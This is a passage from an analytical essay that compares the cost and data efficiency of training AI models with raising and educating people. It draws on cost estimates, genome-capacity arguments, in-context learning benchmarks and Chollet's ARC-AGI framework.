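Within that limit, the length of a run depends mainly on how many chips the developer can get. With 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the same run would take 180 days and produce practically the same model from the same data. A training time of three months is therefore a poor measure of how fast a model learns. It also leaves out the earlier experiments and the construction of the data centre, which takes about two years for a one-gigawatt site, according to Epoch AI.

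Developers could let a run continue for years, but it wouldn't pay. Epoch AI looked at 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a long run has to start with older chips and methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and spends the same amount each month. A run of T years has to start T years before that date. If chips and methods together improve r-fold a year, the result is proportional to

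T × r^(−T),

which is greatest when T = 1/ln r. Epoch AI puts progress at 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for computing per dollar, so r is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A two-year run would achieve less than half as much. Parents have no similar reason to wait, since next year's babies won't learn four times as fast.

The calculation assumes smooth progress, and its inputs are so uncertain that the result could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. On current trends, runs will reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training since 2018, so once runs reach the limit, developers will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

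### The price of a model

*The price of the frontier*, by Dror Poleg, tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. These estimates include a run's electricity and the share of the hardware's life that it uses up. The record has roughly doubled each year since early 2023, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive recent ones. In 2024 Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which still looks reasonable.

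Another method is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for a chip with the same peak speed as those that trained Grok 4. At those prices, Grok 4's run cost between $370 million and $740 million. Their formula for models with a known FLOP total is

cost = FLOP ÷ (FLOP per hour actually achieved) × price per hour.

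If chips run at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, pretraining the largest K2 model costs about $5 million. So a very capable model can cost a hundredth as much as a frontier one.

Both methods count only the cost of the final run and leave out the experiments and unreleased models that take up most of a developer's research computing. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese developers. If those shares are typical, a company that spends $1 billion on final runs spends about $4 billion to $10 billion on all its research computing.

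Whether to include the experiments depends on the comparison. They belong in a count of what a company paid. But a student's school fees don't cover the years Newton spent on calculus, and a developer who copies known methods can similarly skip much of the exploration. Denain and Wu looked for this effect by checking whether such developers devote a larger share of their computing to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

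In its 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of AI development costs to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy. Including staff therefore raises the total by about 41–96% over hardware and energy alone.

Developers also pay specialists to write examples and grade answers. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the companies supplying this work have billions of dollars in annual revenue, and he expects tens of billions soon. These companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to draft market research.

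Company accounts give a better idea of the full cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. After allowing for free users, the article estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That money covered several models, including some not yet released, so it isn't the cost of any single model. Anthropic's spending on computing is still rising fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

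### The price of an upbringing

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015, through age 17. Consumer prices have risen by more than a third since then, so that is about $320,000 in today's prices. Housing is the largest expense. The estimate excludes university and what taxpayers spend on the child.

The US Census Bureau reported that public schools spent an average of $15,633 per pupil in the 2022 financial year. At that rate, the thirteen years from kindergarten to the end of high school cost about $203,000. This includes running costs such as teachers' pay, but not the construction of schools.

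Neither figure includes parents' time. If two parents together give a child two hours a day for 18 years, that is about 13,000 hours, worth $263,000 at $20 an hour, which is more than the public cost of the schooling. A student who spends four years at university instead of taking a job at $35,000 a year also gives up $140,000 in wages. The cost of producing one surgeon should include a share of what was spent on students who dropped out, just as a training budget may include failed runs, but an average per pupil does not show that share.

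The full cost of a graduate could therefore exceed $900,000, excluding tuition. But most of that money would be spent whether or not the child took a job, and much of it pays for housing and food rather than skills. The worked example below uses $300,000 per educated adult, slightly less than the family alone spends.

### Cost per working copy

If a model costs F to develop and c per copy to run, and the development cost is spread over n working copies, each copy costs F/n + c.

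With F at $1 billion and training costs alone, the model matches the educated adult at

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 3,300 copies.

At a million copies, each one's share of the training is $1,000. The K2 model's $5 million would break even at 17 copies.

An educated person can work for much longer than a model stays useful, so the comparison should account for how long each lasts. Over a career that may last 40 years, $300,000 of education comes to $7,500 a year. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* counts three new model families between April and early September 2026, though a new family doesn't always require a new pretraining run. If a model that costs $1 billion to train lasts a year, spreading that cost over about 133,000 copies brings it down to $7,500 per copy.

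Running costs matter more than training costs for most workers, whether human or machine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The tenth of researchers who used AI the most spent at least $23,000 a day.

One researcher's $2,400 a day pays for several agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's findings, reports 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, or $105,000 for a year of 250 days. The true cost is higher if 5.7 is an average, because a few very heavy users would raise it above the number of agent workdays the median researcher gets for $2,400.

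List prices also include profit and a contribution to training, so adding F/n to them would count the training cost twice. A developer working out whether a model will recover its training cost should use the cost of serving it. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's serving costs are a similar share of its revenue, an agent working eight hours a day costs OpenAI roughly $16,000 a year to run.

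The table assumes that a skilled worker costs $150,000 a year to employ. Each row after the first builds on the one before it.

| Assumption | Saving per worker matched | Workers the model must match |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of training against $300,000 of education | $300,000, once | 3,300 |
| The model lasts one year and a career lasts 40 | $7,500 a year | 133,000 |
| Add pay and running costs | $141,500 a year | 7,100 |
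| Developing the model costs $5 billion | $141,500 a year | 35,000 |
| One worker's output takes two copies and an hour of checking a day | $106,000 a year | 47,000 |

The last row is there because an agent's workday isn't equal to a person's. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes a person needs a long time to correct. Two copies and an hour of checking are guesses, and a harder job might need far more of both.

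A shortage of chips is unlikely to prevent a developer from reaching these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips by the end of 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once. The developer also needs enough customers who want the same kind of work done.

Employers don't pay directly for either the training run or the upbringing, so they compare a salary with the AI's list price. A survey of 101 OpenAI research employees offers some evidence of what coding agents are worth to their users. It asked what they would give up for three months to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. The question was hypothetical and concerned their employer's own product, so the figure may be too high.

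### How quickly a model loses its value

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI finding that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. Epoch AI measured this by the cost of answering a multiple-choice science question with a model that gets at least 81.25% of them right, so the rate may differ for long tasks. If it applied generally, and a developer sold the same amount of work every month while matching the market price, the model's revenue over its whole life would be

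first year's revenue at the opening price ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.39 years' worth.

If the price fell by 92% a year, the developer would have to recover F from the equivalent of less than five months' sales at the opening price. A surgeon's fee for a routine operation is unlikely to fall that fast.

Cheaper competitors add to the pressure. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta's Muse* gives list prices of $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark. It also cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that frontier models' share of AI spending fell from 53% to 45% during August 2026. But OpenAI found that its business customers' weekly requests to its frontier models rose 3.5-fold per active user between April and November, while their requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Both findings can be true because customers can send more requests to OpenAI's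 best models while spending even more elsewhere.

### When wasteful learning pays

Patel thinks models learn far less efficiently than people, but that this doesn't matter for many jobs. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the student would be old before finishing it and could then work on only one project at a time. An AI developer can train a model on the same code quickly by using thousands of chips, and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

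If a model costs k times as much to train as a person, its training cost per worker is lower than a person's once more than k copies are at work. A $1 billion model costs 3,300 times as much to train as the adult in the example, but spread over a billion sessions, its training costs $1 per session. Halving the data it needs would save the developer money but would not greatly change what a user pays.

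Anthropic's accounts support this. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.29 billion, and 66% of that, or about $10.8 billion, remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That is more than twice what it spent on training in all of 2025. The comparison leaves out salaries, and some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic was still training in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the company still makes an operating loss, mainly because of its spending on research and development.

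Patel's argument depends on many customers wanting the same skill. He thinks this holds for the common tasks of programmers, analysts and accountants, which developers can add to the training data one after another. The argument works less well for rare tasks. Suppose teaching a model a new skill takes 300 specialists, each working 200 hours at $100 an hour, which costs $6 million. That is $60 per worker if 100,000 people do that work, but $300,000 per worker if only 20 do, as much as the whole upbringing in the example. An educated adult could probably learn the job in weeks.

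Patel also doubts that developers can train AI for everything in a common job. He thinks software engineering is one of the jobs that present unfamiliar problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the idea that each skill needs its own training. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, he compares reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, trained on a narrow range of literary text, did poorly on anything else. Training on a broad sample of the web allowed GPT-2 to do tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly estimating the relationship between them. Amodei expects reinforcement learning on a wide enough range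 of tasks to generalize in the same way. If he is right, a rare skill will eventually cost a developer almost nothing extra.

Patel replied that companies still pay to teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack, which would be odd if models could learn them on their own. Skills remain uneven even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models. These results don't show which man is right, because the second kind of task may simply be harder.

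A skill also costs more per year when the work changes quickly. If the $6 million of examples stays useful for ten years, the skill costs $600,000 a year. If the tools or rules change every six months and the developer has to start again each time, it costs $12 million a year. Often the developer can avoid this, because a model can read the new manual as part of its input. The problem is greatest when the new way of working takes practice.

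### Skills learned on the job

Some of a worker's most valuable skills can't be taught in advance. Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. For years he has tried to build tools for his business with language models, including one that picks the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' work at seven out of ten, but he can't coach them over time as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

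Amodei answered that Anthropic's customers rarely complain that its coding agent is new to their companies. A programmer may take six months to learn a large program, while the model reads it at the start of a task. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of learning on the job. He also noted that a person would need days or weeks to read the million tokens that fit into a model's input.

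Patel pointed out that programming may be a special case, because most of what a newcomer needs to know is already written in the code. Few video editors record why they cut one joke and kept another. Patel also said that users find models get worse at using their input when it becomes very long. Amodei considers this an engineering problem that developers can solve by training on longer inputs and finding enough memory to handle them.

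Even where written notes are good enough, the model has to read them again in every session, while a person remembers last month's work at no extra cost. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, reading a million tokens of notes at the start of 20 sessions a day would cost $200 a day, or $50,000 over a working year, though developers often charge less for repeated text.

Amodei saw a good chance that within a year or two researchers would solve continual learning, in which a single model keeps learning as it works. That would remove most of the rereading. If a developer could also transfer what one copy had learned to the others, a six-month apprenticeship would become another one-off cost to divide by n, whereas Patel has to wait six months for each new editor.

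## Evolution, upbringing and inherited knowledge as earlier training

A new apprentice has already been through childhood and school, and was born with a brain that evolution had shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a model begins pretraining with random parameters. Comparing the two requires deciding how much of the apprentice's history to count as training.

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pretraining and reinforcement learning lie between evolution and learning within a person's lifetime, because they have to supply much of what a newborn already has. He orders human learning from slowest to fastest as evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction, and places in-context learning between long-term and short-term learning. He accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a genuine puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't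 matter.

The analogy explains the gap only if evolution gave people something that replaces a great deal of data. It also implies that a pretrained model should learn new things about as quickly as an educated adult.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion bases. There are four kinds of base, so each one carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

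Dwarkesh Patel argues that the genome is far too small to store a pretrained model, since a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which would be a whole byte for each base. The correct figure is smaller, which strengthens his argument. Even the largest K2 model, at 758 gigabytes, would take about a thousand genomes to store.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a similar calculation for the brain's wiring. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

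10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A small enough animal doesn't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and by the same method a full list would take only about 7 kilobytes.

The argument is weaker if the trained network is small. At four bits per parameter, the genome's 750 megabytes could hold 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest version of GPT-2. But the genome also has to encode instructions for building and running the rest of the body, and people share many of its genes with yeast.

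Even a small genome can carry valuable information. Zador points out that "given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it best" is a short instruction that leads to a very large network. A good learning rule might take only a few kilobytes and save a learner most of the experience it would otherwise need. The genome is therefore too small to pass on a large store of facts, but it could pass on a talent for learning. Nobody is born knowing English vocabulary or organic chemistry, and a model learns these from some of its trillions of training tokens.

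### Wiring rules and drives

Zador thinks the genome holds rules for wiring a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is as short for a large brain as for a small one, and the cortex may repeat one basic circuit many times. Some inherited wiring produces complete behaviours. Deer mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Other wiring prepares an animal to learn. A rat pup's brain begins to map its surroundings the first time the pup explores outside the nest, but the pup still has to learn what is where.

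Zador therefore doubts that a clever learning algorithm explains most of what animals can do. In 2019 he already held a view close to Amodei's. He argued that training an artificial network has to replace both evolution and the learning an animal does in its lifetime, so it could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning.

A developer who adapts an existing model usually starts from all of its parameters, while an animal inherits only what its genome can encode, a limit Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*. He suspects that this limit is useful because it favours general rules over details that suit one environment. The human genome could have evolved to be larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times its size. If he is right, a pretrained model starts with far more facts than a newborn but perhaps with a less general way of learning.

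Most of Zador's examples are abilities that animals have needed for millions of years. They are less useful for explaining how an adult learns programming, which is too recent to have shaped human evolution.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, puts more weight on what the brain learns to pursue. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggests that evolution built many specialised reward and error signals, which switch on in different parts of the brain at different ages. AI developers mostly use simple training targets, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone relies on Byrnes's theory that the brain has a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a mostly fixed part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies reflexes, drives and rewards.

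One of his examples is fear of spiders. An inborn circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another circuit learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex, and eventually the word "spider" triggers it. Evolution had to specify the flinch and the way of learning from it, but not the word. Patel adds that this would help explain why such a small genome is enough, because a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up little space.

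*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, shows how a built-in reward can guide learning without a teacher grading each attempt. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these signals.

Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that the brain has a fixed part full of special-purpose circuits and a cortex that repeats a simpler design, but the study doesn't measure how much experience those circuits save. Marblestone calls his emphasis on rewards a hunch, and Byrnes himself attributes most of the human advantage to the brain's learning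 algorithm.

Evolution probably gave people something that replaces data, but nobody can yet quantify it. The brain's rewards and wiring rules would be easy for a developer to copy once someone had found them. Evolution found them through an enormous search, estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP in Cotra's evolution anchor.

### One more skill

Patel's second objection holds regardless of how much evolution contributed. If pretraining fully makes up for evolution and childhood, a trained model starts level with an educated adult and should need about as much teaching to learn the next thing. But the model still needs hundreds of experts and repeated attempts. Patel imagines a person who needed decades of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn how to polish a Word file.

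Those numbers are for training that changes the model's parameters. A trained model can also learn in context. For example, it can read the manual for an unfamiliar programming interface once and then use the interface correctly.

A model needs far fewer examples when they are placed in its input than when it is trained further on them. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in the input worked as well as further training on 5,000. *MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of mathematics and had models work out the new rules from examples. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Much of the need for examples therefore comes from how developers teach the model. In the first study, however, performance fell sharply once the input held more than 900 examples.

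Models also struggle to learn complicated new material in context. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 sets of documents containing information the models were unlikely to have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks based on these documents, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, the solve rate was below 1%, so the models did learn from them, but not enough to solve most of the tasks. They did worst when they had to discover a law from experimental data or work within a simulation. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and later models may do much better.

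Patel's own example was a new programming language. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on 80 simple problems in each of five deliberately strange languages. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. In another, Befunge-98, a program can run up, down, left or right across the page. Models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the best result in any of the five languages was 11.2%. Evidently the models could solve the problems but couldn't write the solutions in these languages.

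Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) described a way round this. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program, so an agent can work in a language it knows and have its program generate code in the unfamiliar one. A human programmer faced with Brainfuck might well do the same. This is a sensible use of earlier education, though not quite the same as becoming fluent in the new language.

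### People and models on the same new task

None of these scores shows how an educated adult would have done. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same 20 new text games, with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Each player had five attempts at most games and ten at the hardest. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game without using AI or code. They were paid, with a bonus for the top scores.

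The table shows scores on a scale where 100 is the best known or estimated result for each game. The last column compares the average of the later attempts with that of the early ones.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
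| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are the programs the models used to play the games. The top row overstates human performance because it combines the best result in each game, chosen afterwards from more than 20 students, while the models' scores are averages over repeated runs. With the same number of attempts, the leading models did almost as well as the best students and nearly twice as well as the average student. Some of the students may not have tried very hard, and the models could write programs to help with calculations.

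The models' parameters didn't change, so all the improvement came from in-context learning. In a separate comparison, Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points when its input included a record of its earlier attempts, and got slightly worse without that record.

People still learned differently from the agents. The best students varied their actions more from one attempt to the next. After a setback, they set a new personal best on the following attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Opus 5. One agent tried a single combination of gems, failed, and wrote itself a rule against many combinations it had never tried. Some models also had trouble when the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 points per attempt instead of 4.9, while Opus 5 slowed much less.

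In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models with 32 people who had learned simple video games while in a brain scanner. The models received a text description of each scene and some general advice about such games. They typically needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Programs that learned each game from scratch, including EfficientZero V2, needed orders of magnitude more. This is good evidence for Amodei's view, because pretraining seems to have supplied much of what those programs lacked.

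The people solved 75% of the levels, though, while the models solved 11% to 65%. After a first win, people also needed fewer steps to win again, typically 32 compared with 45 to 88 for the models. The smaller models often took longer because they repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

In the ten games of *Language and Experience* (2025), the median human participant solved nine within ten lives. Agents that relied on a language model alone never solved more than one level of any game, and in most games they often solved none. Models have improved quickly at this kind of game.

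People still do better than models in some smaller experiments. In the number game, a player learns that a number, such as 16, fits a hidden concept and judges which other numbers fit it. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) reports that people could generalise from one example, while models needed more and relied more on mathematical rules. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an alchemy task in which learners chose which recipes to practise. GPT-5 and two other models scored higher than people on average during practice, but most models did worse than people on the tests afterwards, apparently because they had learned less about the recipes while collecting points.

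The extra-skill objection is no longer convincing as a general claim about trained models, because the leading ones can learn the rules of a small new world in as few attempts as a student. It still applies to skills that don't fit into a model's input or that need long practice, and those are the skills developers pay experts to teach. A model also loses what it learned in context unless it gets its notes again, so Amodei seems about right to place in-context learning between short-term and long-term learning.

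### The education in the training text

Inherited knowledge is a third kind of earlier training, alongside evolution and upbringing. Patel mentions the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how societies accumulate knowledge that no individual could work out alone. Some beans are poisonous unless the cook carries out about ten steps correctly, and people found those steps by trial and error over generations. A child learns them from a parent in an afternoon. Most of what a school teaches has a similar history, so a person's apparent sample efficiency comes partly from earlier people's experiments.

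A language model also inherits this knowledge, through text. Its training data contain the conclusions of educated people, and often their explanations, worked examples and corrections of one another's mistakes. Human education is therefore an input to AI training, although electricity bills and FLOP totals don't include it. Training on text generated by other models still depends on human education, because those models learned from human writing. A machine can sometimes learn without inherited human knowledge, as AlphaZero did with board games, but those games have fixed rules that determine who has won.

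GPT-3's developers had a collection of 500 billion tokens, or about 375 billion words. At 300 words an hour, the rate Tomlinson and colleagues used for a human author, writing it would take

375 × 10⁹ ÷ 300 = 1.25 billion hours,

or 625,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. That is about 15,600 forty-year careers, and each of those writers would first have needed an education. At $300,000 apiece, educating them would cost $4.7 billion.

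*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to produce the training data of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. The estimates are 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Developers have collected most of the text from the public internet for almost nothing, and the paper argues that they should pay the people who wrote that text.

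Whether authors deserve payment is a separate question from what went into training a model. People wrote most of this text for other readers and would have written it anyway. Counting the whole cost of their education as part of the model's training would be like charging a student for the life's work of everyone on the reading list. But leaving that cost out altogether makes it look as though a data centre produced the model's knowledge from electricity. School fees similarly leave out the cost of educating the people whose work students read.

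### Moving the starting point

The table compares the largest K2 model with a person from several starting points. The comparison from birth uses the 32-year lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP and the 370 million words a person would hear and read in that time at Patel's rate.

The comparison that starts from adulthood assumes that a person and a model both want to use a new programming tool with a 100,000-word manual. The person spends 40 hours on it, including 100 exercises, which takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of brain activity. The model either reads the manual once, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or learns the tool by reinforcement learning, making 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and producing 5,000 tokens per attempt. Reinforcement learning takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, at eight FLOP per active parameter for each token (two to generate it and six to train on it). The figures for the manual and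 the practice are invented.

| Where the count starts | Data, model compared with person | Computation, model compared with person |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems, for the person only | – | 1/(5 × 10¹⁶) |
| First nervous systems, for both | – | 1 |
| Birth, and the start of pretraining | 41,000 times as many words | 2 times |
| Adulthood, and a trained model that reads the manual | The same manual | 1/24,000 |
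| Adulthood, and a trained model that practises | 100,000 times as many attempts | 64 times |

Counting evolution only for the person makes the model's training look absurdly small. Evolution should count for both, because the model learns from human writing. It is then so much larger than everything else that the ratio between the totals is about 1. If the count starts at birth instead, the model takes in far more words than the person, but the two use similar amounts of computation.

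In the last two rows, the starting point is the same, so the difference in the result comes from the method of learning. The model could reread the manual about 24,000 times with the computation the person used to learn the tool. That is an advantage if one reading is enough to do the job, but if the tool takes practice to use well, the developer must again pay for millions of attempts.

An employer choosing between a graduate and an existing model can reasonably start the comparison at adulthood, because the graduate's education and the model's training are both complete. That starting point doesn't work for someone asking whether the brain has a better learning algorithm, because the trained model learns quickly as a result of training on trillions of tokens. Starting from birth would answer that question only if we knew how much a newborn's wiring and drives contribute to learning. Dubey's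 experiments with altered video games don't show how much of people's advantage came from evolution and how much from childhood.

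## What training cost says about capability and generality

How much training a learner needed matters to an employer only if it predicts how well the learner will handle unfamiliar work. Many people think it does. For example, a colleague who learns a new accounting system in a morning will probably manage the next one too. By that standard, an AI model that needed trillions of words of training text looks weak, however well it does in exams.

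### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, turned this intuition into a definition. He argued that beating people at chess or a video game proves little, because developers can give a system any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that, for each new situation in a game, finds the most similar one in its memory and repeats the action that worked there. With enough recorded situations, it would play almost any video game well, but more data would never make it better at learning a different game.

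He also gave a real example, OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play in the team battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the learner already knew, how much experience it had and how far the test differs from the practice. In outline, each task contributes

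skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and a system's intelligence is a weighted average over the tasks. Chollet measures these terms with algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that the practice examples don't supply. Priors are the share that the learner held at the start. Experience counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the learner. Suppose two learners reach the same skill and both start with a tenth of the solution. If one needs experience worth another tenth and the other needs seven tenths, the first scores four times as high.

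The formula doesn't include money, energy or computing, so a large electricity bill doesn't make a system less intelligent in Chollet's sense. Counts of raw data can't be used in it either, because much of a model's 15 trillion tokens, like much of what a child sees, is irrelevant to any particular task. Nobody can calculate the terms for a large model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. In practice the definition is a guide to designing tests, which is the main use Chollet intended.

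*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one. The doubt matters more now than it did in 2019, because most people would call a system intelligent if it learned slowly but then proved theorems that nobody else could.

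Chollet also thinks generality is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He proposes measuring AI on human tasks because people can judge those, not because human ability is universal.

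### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, in which extra knowledge should help as little as possible. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no words and assume only ideas that some psychologists think people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

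A public competition in 2025 used a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and the winning program solved 24% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next winner, a system by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

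ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard software with 81.2%.

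ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels. It used 51.7% fewer on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. This is strong evidence against the general claim that models learn new things less efficiently than people. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games are a limited test in closed environments.

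The action count also leaves out pretraining and any practice on similar games, both of which would be part of the model's priors in Chollet's formula. The foundation can keep its test games private, but anyone can study the public ones and generate thousands of similar games for practice.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, drew a similar link between practice and generality in a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*. He described two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find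 and then generate variations.

He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but so much less well in use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He also suspected that developers, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind.

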